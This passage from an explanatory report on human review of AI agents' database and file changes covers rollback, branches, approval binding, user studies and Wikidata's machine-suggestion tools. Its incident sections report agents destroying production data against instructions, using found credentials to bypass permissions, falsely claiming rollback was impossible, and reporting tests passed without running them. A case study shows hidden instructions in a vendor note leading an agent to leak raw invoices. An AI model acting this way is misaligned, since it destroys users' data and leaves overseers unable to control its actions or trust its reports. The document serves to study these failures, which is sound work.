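          old.sales_team, new.sales_team;
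```

The percent signs stand for any text, so the filter matches every address that contains "Washington". In this invented example, the company has 120 customers in Washington state, but the command also changes 25 in Washington, D.C., and 18 in other states on a Washington Street. The last two lines make the database list the rows it has changed, with old and new values, so the output is a diff. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, has been able to return the old values since version 18, but some other databases cannot list changed rows at all.

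| Method | What the reviewer sees | Does it reveal the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the command | A filter on "Washington" | Only to someone who thinks of D.C. or street names |
| Counting the changed rows | 163 | Only to someone who knows it should be 120 |
| Reading the returned rows | 163 addresses | Yes, if the reviewer gets as far as a wrong one |
| Counting the returned rows by state | 120 in Washington, 25 in D.C., 18 elsewhere | Yes, at a glance |
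| Checking ten random returned rows | Two or three wrong customers, on average | Very probably (a 96% chance that at least one is wrong) |

The reviewer can then roll back the update and ask for a filter on the state column instead. The command alone was hard to judge because it gives a rule whose effect depends on what the table contains. Someone who had never seen the address column could read the command carefully and find nothing wrong.

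Whether someone can try a change and then roll it back depends on the database and the command. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) ran the same scripted mistakes on PostgreSQL, SQLite, MySQL and MariaDB. All four restored rows that a script had deleted inside a transaction and then rolled back, but only PostgreSQL and SQLite restored a whole deleted table. MySQL and MariaDB commit automatically before they delete a table, so anyone who tested that command there, planning to roll it back, would lose the table.

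An open transaction also blocks other people from changing the same rows, so a reviewer who takes a break before deciding could hold up the sales department. Teams can avoid this by rolling back the transaction, sending the results to the reviewer and running the command again after approval, but by then the data may have changed.

### Dry runs, copies and branches

A dry run reports what a command would do without doing it. For the update above, the agent could run a query with the same filter to list the 163 customers. The query changes nothing, but it can miss indirect effects. For example, many databases have rules that delete a customer's invoices along with the customer. A query on the customer table wouldn't show those invoices, and the row count reported by the delete command usually wouldn't include them. Some commands that look like dry runs actually make the change. PostgreSQL's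 EXPLAIN only shows how the database would carry out an update, but EXPLAIN ANALYZE carries it out.

A team can see a change's indirect effects by running it on a staging copy and then producing the usual invoices and reports from that copy. But copying a large database takes time and space, so some newer databases offer branches. *BranchBench* (2026) defines a branch as a named, isolated version of a database that can change independently and shares unchanged data with the original. *Zeta-Lite* (2026) describes how an agent would create a branch, make its changes there, inspect the outcome, and then either merge the branch into the main database or drop it.

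Agents already use branches heavily. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that at the database company Neon, agents created 20 times as many branches and performed 50 times as many rollbacks as people did. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) found that many systems took seconds or minutes to create a branch, and that none could efficiently run queries across branches. Reviewers need such queries to compare a branch with the main database. *BranchBench* assumes that nobody else is using the database, so it doesn't show what happens when colleagues edit the main version before the merge.

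### Rules that the database enforces

A constraint is a rule that the database checks on every write, regardless of who approved it. If the company kept a list of which team serves each state, a constraint could require every customer's state and team to match that list. The database would reject the Washington update because another team serves D.C. Unlike human reviewers, constraints aren't affected by fatigue, but they catch only the kinds of error that someone anticipated.

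Limiting an agent's permissions can't replace inspecting its changes, because a correct update and one that is too broad need the same permission. In the scripted tests by Kaya and colleagues, accounts with restricted permissions stopped none of the mass updates. A filter that blocked dangerous-looking commands stopped all of them, but the researchers had written both the filter and the mistakes, and none of those updates had a WHERE clause. The Washington update has one, so a check for a missing WHERE clause would let it through.

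AI models don't reliably add checks for rules that the database doesn't enforce. In *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra to write SQL for six changes to a university database, five times each. Each change was subject to one of these unenforced rules, such as a limit of five students per adviser. When the prompt left out the rules, none of the 60 commands checked them.

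When the prompt stated the rules, 40 of the 60 commands were designed to do nothing, without giving an error, if a rule forbade the change. An agent could then report success when it had changed nothing, and only the row count of zero would show this. Another 15 raised an error, although some of these checks could fail if two people wrote to the database at once. Four had no check, and one response was empty. For one rule, the average command a reviewer would have to read grew from 16 words to 153. Kalumin and Deshpande judged the commands by inspecting them, so they did not measure how often the errors would occur in use.

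### Scripts that change a table's structure

A migration is a script that changes the structure of a database, for example by adding, renaming or removing columns. Migrations are often short, so reading them is more useful than reading a long list of edits, but a line that looks harmless can destroy a lot of data. If a developer renames the column "phone" to "telephone", software that generates the migration by comparing the old structure with the new one may treat the change as one column removed and another added. The migration would then delete every phone number and create an empty column.

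Replit, whose AI agent builds apps for its customers, describes a review process for database changes. When a customer publishes an app, the software flags changes that could remove data and asks the customer to confirm any renaming. The customer can test the app on a temporary copy of the live database with the changes applied. The software updates the live database only after the customer approves.

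A test copy of the database needs realistic data, because whether a migration works often depends on the existing values. Converting a column from text to numbers can succeed on ten test records and fail on a live table that contains "n/a". On MySQL and MariaDB, each structural command commits separately, so a script that fails partway through can leave some of its changes in place.

### How much can a sample reveal?

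A reviewer can read 163 rows, but probably not 100,000. If a share *q* of the changed rows is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* rows contains at least one wrong row is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ,

provided that the sample is small compared with the table. The last column below assumes that the reviewer recognises 60% of the wrong rows in the sample, like the average participant in the spreadsheet experiments.

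| Random rows checked, with 1% of all rows wrong | Chance that the sample contains an error | Chance that the reviewer notices one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.8% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 26.0% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 83.6% |

If a reviewer who misses nothing checks a random sample of 300 changed rows and finds no errors, it is unlikely that more than about 1% of all the changes are wrong. In an update of 100,000 rows, that could still leave 1,000 errors. A sample is also unlikely to catch a single serious mistake. If one supplier's bank details are wrong among 10,000 changed rows, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including that supplier.

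Errors often occur in clusters, for example when one source file has its columns in a different order. Clustering makes no difference if the reviewer picks individual rows at random from the whole update, but it makes errors easier to miss if the reviewer opens a few blocks of neighbouring rows, which is quicker. If the 100,000 rows came from 1,000 files of 100 rows each, and ten files were entirely wrong, the error rate would still be 1%, but someone who checked every row of three random files would have only about a 3% chance of seeing an error, despite reading 300 rows. Checking one row from each file would mean reading 1,000 rows, and would include an error from every bad file. Reviewers who know where errors are likely to cluster can therefore do much better by sampling from each group or counting changes by group, as with the states above.

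### Approving one change and committing another

Suppose the reviewer approves the corrected Washington update at ten o'clock, when it would change 120 rows, and the agent runs it at two. In the meantime, one colleague has moved one of the 120 customers, a hospital, to a special accounts team, and another has added five new customers in Washington state. The same command now overwrites the hospital's new assignment and assigns five customers that the reviewer never saw.

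An approval has to apply to a specific change to a specific version of the data. The software can save the identifier, old values and new values of each row the reviewer saw, then check at commit time that the old values still match. If any of those rows has changed, the software rolls back the whole update and returns it to the reviewer. The check has to cover both the column being changed and the columns that justified the change. For example, an update might assign a customer to a new sales team because of where the customer lives. If the customer moves to Oregon after the review, the old sales team may still be recorded, but the reason for the new one no longer applies.

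The check and the update must also run in one transaction that prevents other users from changing the rows in between. Software could instead reject the update if anything in the table had changed, but in a busy table almost every approval would expire before anyone could use it.

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose a general way of binding an approval to an action. The software records what the reviewer saw, the decision, and a hash of the approved item, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the item. A separate component holds the only credential that can carry out the action. Before acting, it checks that

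- the agent's work passed through the required approval step,
- the approval policy and the record of past decisions are the versions fixed at the start,
- the item still matches the approved fingerprint, and
- any reuse of an earlier decision, or any automatic decision, was valid.

If a check fails, the component blocks the action. An agent that changed one character of an approved SQL script would need a new approval.

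The design doesn't isolate the data from other users' edits, though. If the fingerprint covered only the script, the Washington update would pass every check at two o'clock even though the table had changed. A database team would have to include the rows' old values in the approved item and compare them with the current values during the commit.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by replaying 271,035 records from code review, translation and writing assistance. The fingerprints matched wherever the records contained the approved item. A component that checks for missing or wrong approval steps gave the right answer on all 999 artificial plans. The researchers have not tested the design on a database, in live use or against an existing approval system. Nor have they tested whether it helps reviewers make better decisions, and a careless approval would still pass the checks.

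### How well do people check SQL written by AI?

The available user studies cover queries, which read data, not updates. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) gave 20 people who knew SQL the same 12 questions about three databases. Half used a commercial tool in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote SQL that they could inspect, edit and run. The other half wrote the SQL themselves. The AI group took about 31% less time per question but answered 46% correctly, compared with 64% for the other group.

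The difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and part of it came from one participant whose tool timed out on 11 of the 12 questions. Without that person, the AI group's score was 50%. In both groups, most wrong answers came from SQL that ran normally and returned plausible results. Asked how many authors were named Adam, four of the ten people with the AI tool submitted a filter for any name containing "Adam". The filter also matched the surname Adams, so it returned 39 authors instead of 21. This is the same mistake as the Washington filter, and these participants could see the SQL.

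The researchers did not keep the model's first attempts, so nobody can tell how many of its errors participants caught before submitting an answer, and the scores do not measure this.

Seeing a query's intermediate results may help users get the query right. *QueryGenie* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that first shows how it has matched the words of a question to columns in the database, then divides the query into steps that the user can run and correct individually. Twelve participants answered 90.3% of questions correctly with this tool and 66.7% with an ordinary chat tool that used the same model. They took longer with the new tool, at 203 seconds per question instead of 130. The study was small and was run by the tool's developers. It also compared whole tools, so the improvement may not come from the intermediate results alone.

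Other results are mixed. Ipeirotis and Zheng describe an experiment by Ning and colleagues in which three interfaces for repairing AI-written SQL made people neither significantly faster nor more accurate than editing the SQL directly. They also describe a study in which participants completed 85% of tasks correctly with SQLucid, a tool that links explanations to the matching parts of the SQL, compared with 56% and 67% with two older tools. *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (Sullivan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16 people generally trusted the AI model but differed widely in how much of the work they gave it.

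There is little evidence on how people check AI-written updates, partly because many tools that turn questions into SQL don't allow updates. *AgentNLQ* (2026) describes a tool that blocks commands that would change the database, and *SQL Query Engine* (2026) describes one that opens a read-only connection. People may check a command that changes data more carefully than one that reads it. But an update often returns only a row count, which gives them less to check than a query's table of results.

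### Two deleted production databases

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". SaaStr says he had also declared a freeze on changes and repeated it in eleven all-caps warnings.

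These safeguards were all instructions to the agent, and the software enforced none of them. The app used one database for both development and live data, so the agent could delete live records while working on the app. Lemkin never saw a preview of the deletion.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. The Stack pointed out that Replit had already documented that its rollback feature also reversed database changes. Lemkin eventually tried it, and "the rollback did work", according to a post quoted in AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Fortune reported instead that Lemkin recovered the data manually. Replit has since separated development databases from live ones, and its agent can no longer modify live data directly.

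In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a software company. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless explicitly asked. While working in a test environment, it ran into a problem with its login details, found an access token on the user's computer, and used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume also held backups. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Railway's system did not ask for confirmation.

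Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway's website let people inspect a diff of their changes before applying them and undo a deletion for 48 hours. But the agent sent its command directly to Railway's programming interface, which deleted the volume at once. Railway keeps separate disaster backups in another location, and Tom's Hardware reported that the company restored the data, apparently in full. The 48-hour undo period now applies to the programming interface too.

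The guarded-commit design would have blocked this deletion only if the agent had been unable to find a credential that bypassed the approval check. Kaya and colleagues left an administrator's password in a database table to test whether agents would use such a credential. In 4,032 trials with restricted permissions, agents running on small open models came across the password 106 times and used it in 24 trials, mostly to make changes that the user had requested but the agent's own account could not make.

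Those experiments also support keeping backups out of an agent's reach. In more than half of the trials where agents with full permissions permanently destroyed protected data, the only thing lost was a backup copy stored beside the original. In the scripted tests, backups made by following the vendors' basic instructions restored every protected row on all four databases. No other users made edits between each backup and the mistake, so the tests did not measure how much of other people's work a restore would erase.

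## What information in an approval request changes the decision?

Some actions look harmless in an approval prompt because the reason to refuse them lies in an earlier step. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note that contains hidden instructions, copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor.

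Nothing in the request looks wrong. The agent is allowed to send files, the user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and report.csv is an ordinary name. To see the problem, a reviewer has to connect the attachment with the step that put raw rows into it and with the restriction the user set at the start. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. In a local violation, such as sending a file to a banned recipient, a reviewer can see the problem from the request alone.

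The same thing could happen in the customer table. Suppose the manager tells the agent not to change the tax that any customer pays. The agent may fill in empty country cells, but those cells determine the tax rate, so a reviewer who approves "France" allows a tax change that the manager ruled out.

### Four versions of the same request

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval interfaces. Each person approved or refused 12 requests. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement, so we can only guess whether the results apply to databases.

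- The **short description** was a conventional prompt with a brief account of the next action.
- The **exact arguments** version added the details of the action, such as the file and the recipient.
- The **chronological log** added the user's original instructions and a list of everything the agent had done, in order.
- The **organised facts** version contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the consequence of the action. It quoted the user's restriction at the top and highlighted the relevant steps. Just above the buttons, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It left the reviewer to judge whether this broke the restriction.

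| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Comprehension score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 57.1% |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 67.9% |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 76.7% |
| Organised facts | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 81.7% |

The catch rate rose from 45% with the short description to about 76% with the organised facts. Even 45% is far above the 13.6% catch rate among Anthropic's testers for a dangerous command, but Hossain's volunteers had no other work to do, and half of their requests were unsafe.

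Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Reviewers who see the exact arguments can spot a local violation, which a third of the unsafe requests involved, but not the problem with report.csv. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of respondents said they check the file named in a permission request, and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title. Someone who checked only those details would probably have sent the auditor the raw invoices.

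Exact arguments also matter when a prompt offers to remember the answer. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent search for pricing data and chooses "Always Allow" for the search tool. The agent can then search the user's whole home directory without asking again, because the permission covers the tool regardless of folder. The paper's alternative prompt lets the user limit the permission to particular folders or recipients.

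### What the extra catches cost

People who saw more information also refused more legitimate requests and took longer. Whether the extra information is worth these drawbacks depends on how common unsafe requests are. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe (an invented figure) and that people perform as they did in the experiment.

| | Short description | Organised facts |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved (of 10) | 5.5 | 2.4 |
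| Legitimate requests refused (of 990) | 83 | 140 |
| Time for 1,000 decisions | 4.5 hours | 9.2 hours |
| Share of all decisions that are correct | 91.2% | 85.7% |

Stopping about three more unsafe actions would mean 58 more mistaken refusals and nearly five more hours of work. The hours are a rough estimate because they treat the median time as an average. The tradeoff would be worthwhile if each unsafe action leaked a company's invoices, but not if each one misspelled a street name.

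The order of the two interfaces in the last row is also the reverse of the experiment's. Half of the experiment's requests were unsafe, and people made the right decision 80.8% of the time with the organised facts and 68.3% with the short description. When nearly all requests are legitimate, the short description leads to more right decisions because people refuse fewer requests with it. The table may also overstate how well people review with either interface, since people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

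### Did organising the facts help?

The log and the organised version contained the same facts, so comparing them tests whether the arrangement matters. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the organised version. With 20 people in each group, that difference of ten approvals is half an approval per person. It would have disappeared if two people in the log group had each approved one unsafe request instead of all six.

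The 960 decisions contain less information than 960 independent ones would, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other and the same scenarios came up repeatedly. Using a statistical model that allows for this, Hossain and colleagues estimated that organising the facts reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true difference given the model and the data, ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The organised version is therefore probably better, but it may make no difference or be slightly worse. If the true effect is about eight points, an experiment would need roughly 45 people per interface, instead of 20, for the interval to exclude zero.

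The effect on legitimate requests is just as unclear. The estimated effect of organising the facts was a 1.7-point fall in legitimate approvals, but anything from a 10.9-point fall to a 7.5-point rise was plausible. The researchers did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory.

The organised version did no better than the log on violations that depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each interface. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

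A statement that report.csv comes from raw invoice rows can be true without telling the reviewer whether the attachment contains those rows, since a legitimate file of totals is also calculated from them. The first few lines of the file would show whether the rows are there.

### Prompts that show a command but not its effect

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 158 of the reports, the agent had caused confirmed harm, such as overwriting or deleting files or leaking passwords. The rest described ways to attack an agent or flaws that had not yet caused harm.

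The researchers counted the user's review as a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, a prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the user's files. Six reports involved both.

One prompt from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, shows how hard a command can be to read. The user had asked the agent to replace "hello" with "replaced" in one file. The prompt displayed a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched for both words, and it offered to stop asking about that kind of editing command. A diff would have shown one word changing into another. Short commands can be just as uninformative. Approving "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code is in setup.py, which the prompt doesn't show.

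Better prompts could have directly helped in at most 31 of the 290 cases, because users who have turned prompts off won't see the improved ones. But Zhong and colleagues argue that people turn prompts off because they are frequent and uninformative, so the indirect benefit could be larger. The size of that benefit can't be estimated from these reports, because people publish them when something has gone wrong. The collection therefore leaves out the times a user read a prompt and refused, and it can't be used to calculate a rate of harm per prompt.

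Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area and lists the files the agent has actually added, altered, renamed or deleted. The user then commits or discards the changes. When agents could also inspect the effects of each command, they noticed and undid hidden damage in 8 of 11 test tasks. In the other three, the damage looked to the agent like part of the job, and only the user's final review could have stopped it.

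### Clearer displays and false confidence

People can also feel better informed without catching more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of an agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people used the agent's normal display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of these, the agent failed to find the price for a child and estimated it instead, and only three of the six users noticed.

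The second study tested three kinds of summary. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognized this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. The comparison is rough because the summaries covered different tasks. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable, and the flowchart showed little else.

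For the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements with the full record of steps. Each requirement had a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross, with links to the relevant screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one, and half of the answers were wrong.

People missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. When they did spot a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or two more correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that this gain came from people wrongly rejecting two fewer correct answers.

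When people missed an error, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the old display and 4.8 with the new one. With 12 participants, the gains in speed and confidence are both uncertain, though the evidence for the rise in confidence is a little stronger. A column of green check marks could remove the doubt that might lead a reviewer to ask a colleague or open the original source.

A larger study of programming found similar confidence in faulty work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions, but participants left 43 of 71 such defects in place. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or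 5 out of 5. Every participant saw the same kind of checks, so the study doesn't show how much of this confidence came from the word "passed".

### Plans that look right

Plans can mislead reviewers in much the same way, because a sensible plan can still fail. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people an agent that wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans were flawed. Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct the agent as it worked, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

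One task was to make two currency exchanges. The plan put both in a single step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always left out one exchange unless somebody edited the plan. The tutorial had explained this limit, yet 80% to 89% of the people who could not edit the plan said they trusted it to produce the right outcome. Among those who could edit it, only 10% to 13% ended up with both exchanges done.

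Editing did not make people's trust more accurate overall, and it lowered the average quality of the three good plans from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

He et al. counted people as wrong if they trusted any flawed plan, which is a little harsh because a flawed plan can still work. The plan for paying a credit card bill had at least one step that did not match the researchers' reference solution, but the agent still got the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs. The plan for a trip to Japan was faultless, yet only 6% of automatic runs succeeded, mostly because the agent picked an itinerary that did not match the request.

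The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old, and current agents would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But the flaw in the currency plan was hard to see because it concerned how the software would carry out the plan, not what the user wanted. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of its plans, but they may be much better at noticing that a plan isn't what they asked for than that it won't work.

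### The agent's account and an independent record

The green check marks in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues came from the agent's account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the display still showed a check mark. Hossain's interface took its facts from software that recorded the agent's actions, not from the agent's description of them. This may be one reason people caught more with Hossain's richer displays but not with the check marks, though the two experiments differed in many other ways. A direct test would show all reviewers the same layout, filled from the agent's account for some and from an independent record for others.

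*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions, using a collection of 5,851 sessions. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. Much of this omission is unavoidable because a report is a summary. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims.

Claims without any matching action are more serious. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. Another said it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no such command. It is unclear how often this happens, because the AI model that checked the claims often judged them differently from a human reader, and too leniently. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) starts from cases in which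 a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported, so its method finds only claims that someone questioned.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the work it did. A reviewer who compares the plan with the report may therefore see no discrepancy even though the agent did something else.

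In the survey of developers by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of respondents doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed. One interviewee steps in when an agent "claims to have done something but doesn't show me the changes".

For a database, the independent record is often easy to get. After the faulty Washington update in the previous section, an agent might report that it had moved all customers in Washington to the western team. That report matches the request and gives the reviewer no reason to worry. But the database's own list of changed rows has 163 entries, including 43 for customers outside the state.

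Independent records have gaps too. Hossain and colleagues tested their recording software on 120 violations. It detected 107, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. When part of the record was missing, it detected 51 instead of 69 of 80 cumulative violations. Volunteers in the approval experiment approved 24.2% of unsafe requests, but they saw only correct statements about consequences. Reviewers who relied on this software in practice would probably approve more. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether people notice when a statement about consequences is wrong.

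Even a complete record of an edit can leave out information the reviewer needs. If an agent changed an empty country cell to "France", the database would record that change correctly. But a list of the agent's actions would not include the evidence against "France", because that evidence is in the state column, which the agent never edited.

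## What happens when people approve machine suggestions to public databases and medical records?

Wikidata is a free database of facts about people, places and other subjects, and anyone can edit it. In 2015, its volunteer editors had to decide what to do with millions of machine-generated edits that were mostly right. The edits came from Freebase, a similar database that Google had bought in 2010 and was closing down. Each one proposed a statement, such as a person's place of birth, or a reference to support one.

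### Why Wikidata refused a bulk upload

Pellissier Tanon, Vrandečić and colleagues (2016), in *From Freebase to Wikidata*, describe the transfer of Freebase's data to Wikidata, which most of them worked on at Google. Freebase held about three billion facts, but many were duplicates or concerned things that Wikidata does not cover, such as individual music recordings. After matching the two databases and removing duplicates, the team had 14 million new statements, enough to make Wikidata 21% larger.

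A program could have uploaded all the Freebase statements to Wikidata, but Wikidata's editors judged their quality too low. Freebase classified the city of Boston as a person, for example, and gave a small city in France a country code. Pellissier Tanon and colleagues also objected that keeping so many new statements up to date and free of vandalism could overwhelm the existing editors, and that such rapid growth might weaken the editors' sense that the data belonged to them.

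The team also had difficulty with references, because Wikidata's editors want a source for each statement and Freebase had rarely stored any. It took web pages from Knowledge Vault, a Google project that extracts facts from the web, to use as sources. The pages usually stated the fact, and the fact was usually true, but many were on social networks, shopping sites or file-sharing services that Wikidata does not accept as sources. The team therefore had to block a list of websites.

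### One click per statement

The team built the Primary Sources Tool instead of uploading the statements. For users who had switched it on, the tool showed proposed statements in light blue among the existing ones on a Wikidata page. Each proposed statement had links to approve or reject it, as did each reference. One click on "approve" added the statement to Wikidata.

A screenshot in the paper shows why approving a statement and approving its reference are separate decisions. The tool correctly proposed Honolulu as Barack Obama's place of birth, but the reference was a celebrity website's page about the "person of the year". A careful reviewer would approve the statement and reject the reference. Developers later disagreed about whether a new version should attach the links only to references. One objected on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikimedia's developers discuss their work, that people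 would lose the quick way to add a true statement with a poor source.

By January 2016, just over a hundred people had used the tool to make about 90,000 decisions to approve or reject statements. That was roughly 0.6% of the 14 million statements waiting in it. In slides for a talk that April, Pellissier Tanon and colleagues reported that reviewers had approved 137,000 statements and marked 30,000 as wrong, an approval rate of 82%.

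The 18% rejection rate is not an estimate of how much of Freebase was wrong, because reviewers chose which pages to look at and could leave doubtful statements undecided. Nobody reported how many of the approved statements were wrong, so it is unknown what share of the errors reviewers caught.

The slides also show that the ten most active users made 100,000 of the approvals, about three quarters of the total. If one of them habitually approved without opening the source, that habit could have affected thousands of statements.

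At the time, the tool was recording about 650 decisions a day, a rate at which the remaining statements would have taken around 60 years to review. The pace hardly changed over the next three months. Meta-Wiki's *Grants:IEG/StrepHit*, an application for funding to rebuild the tool, reports 231,707 decisions by 19 July 2016. By then, other datasets had brought the number of proposals to 16.5 million.

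Meanwhile, Pellissier Tanon and colleagues had begun using a bot to upload some of the facts that Freebase's users had already reviewed. There were 1.6 million of these facts, which could provide about 250,000 statements that Wikidata lacked, and the bot uploaded the simplest, such as dates of birth. The 250,000 statements slightly outnumbered the decisions people had made with the tool by July, so selecting data that people had already checked seemed likely to add more statements than reviewing them one by one in the tool had.

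### What became of the tool

StrepHit, a project that had extracted 2.6 million facts from web pages, needed people to check them. Its grant application called the tool for doing so "frustrating and almost unusable", and Google's developers had said they had no time to fix bugs. One supporter of the application complained that the "approve" and "reject" buttons often swapped places. A fault like that can make a careful reviewer approve a fact they meant to reject, and the log would record it as an ordinary approval.

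The StrepHit team planned a new version that would make the source easier to check. According to Wikidata's *Primary sources tool*, a reviewer would be able to open a preview of the source with the relevant passage highlighted. In the tool's table of statements, the software could block a decision until the reviewer had opened that preview.

Requiring reviewers to open a source before approving a suggestion would have prevented the most obvious kind of careless approval, though people can open a source without reading it. It would also have slowed a process that was already 60 years behind. The developers marked the source preview as finished in March 2018, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. Their request there for a review before deployment gave no target date because the grant had ended, and in January 2019 they were still arguing on the site about whether anyone had properly reviewed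 the code. It is unclear whether this requirement was ever in use. Wikidata disabled the tool in December 2023.

The slow pace did not necessarily mean that people were careless or uninterested in machine suggestions. Erenrich later built Wwwyzzerdd, a browser extension that lets people copy facts from a Wikipedia article into Wikidata while reading it. People have used it to make more than 100,000 edits. According to figures from Erenrich's *Psychiq and Wwwyzzerdd* (2023), quoted in a reviewer's report, other editors undid 0.69% of these edits, compared with about 1.3% of the edits people made through Wikidata's website on one day in January 2023.

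A Wwwyzzerdd user has the source open by design, which may help. But people who install such an extension are probably more experienced than the website's average visitor, and the comparison covers only one day. Another reviewer wanted the paper to state that Erenrich had checked the quality of the added statements only informally.

### Newcomers check the software, and patrollers check the newcomers

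The Wikimedia Foundation, which also operates Wikidata, uses machine suggestions on Wikipedia to encourage new users to start editing by giving them something small to do. In a task called "Add a link", software picks out words in an article that could link to another article, and the newcomer accepts or rejects each link. In "Add an image", the software suggests pictures for the newcomer to accept or reject.

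On most Wikipedias, readers can see the newcomer's edit as soon as it is published. The newcomer, who may know little about Wikipedia's rules, reviews the suggested link before then. Patrollers, experienced volunteers who know the rules, see it afterwards in a long list of other people's edits and can revert it.

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Growth/Personalized first day/Structured tasks/Add a link/Experiment analysis, December 2021* (2021) reports a controlled experiment with 130,179 new accounts on ten Wikipedias. The software assigned 40% of the accounts to "Add a link", 40% to an older task that sent people to articles needing links but did not suggest any, and 20% to a group that got no tasks.

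| Result | No tasks | "Add a link" |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers whose first article edit survived 48 hours | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Surviving article edits per 1,000 newcomers in two weeks | 319 | 378 |
| Article edits that others reverted within 48 hours | 26.7% | 23.8% |

The revert rate for the older task did not differ significantly from the rate for newcomers without tasks, so the machine suggestions seem to explain the lower rate with "Add a link". But the revert rate covers all the newcomers' edits to articles, not only the suggested links. Adding many easy edits lowers the rate even if the newcomers' other edits are reverted just as often. The rate also leaves out newcomers who never edited, and "Add a link" changed who did edit, so random assignment doesn't guarantee a fair comparison of quality.

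Other evidence on the quality of newcomers' edits is less favourable. A larger experiment on Wikimedia's newcomer tasks found no difference in the share of contributions that the community rejected, according to a review in The Signpost (2024), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors. The Signpost considered "modest gains" a bit generous as a description of the mostly null results.

On 3 September 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation extended "Add a link" from 20% of newcomers on English Wikipedia to all of them. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Product Analytics* compares the month before with the month after. The share of new registered users' article edits that survived 48 hours rose from 82.9% to 83.7%. The rise was statistically significant, but there was no control group, so something else that changed that month could have caused it. Adding more easy edits could also produce a rise this small.

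### Why did patrollers object?

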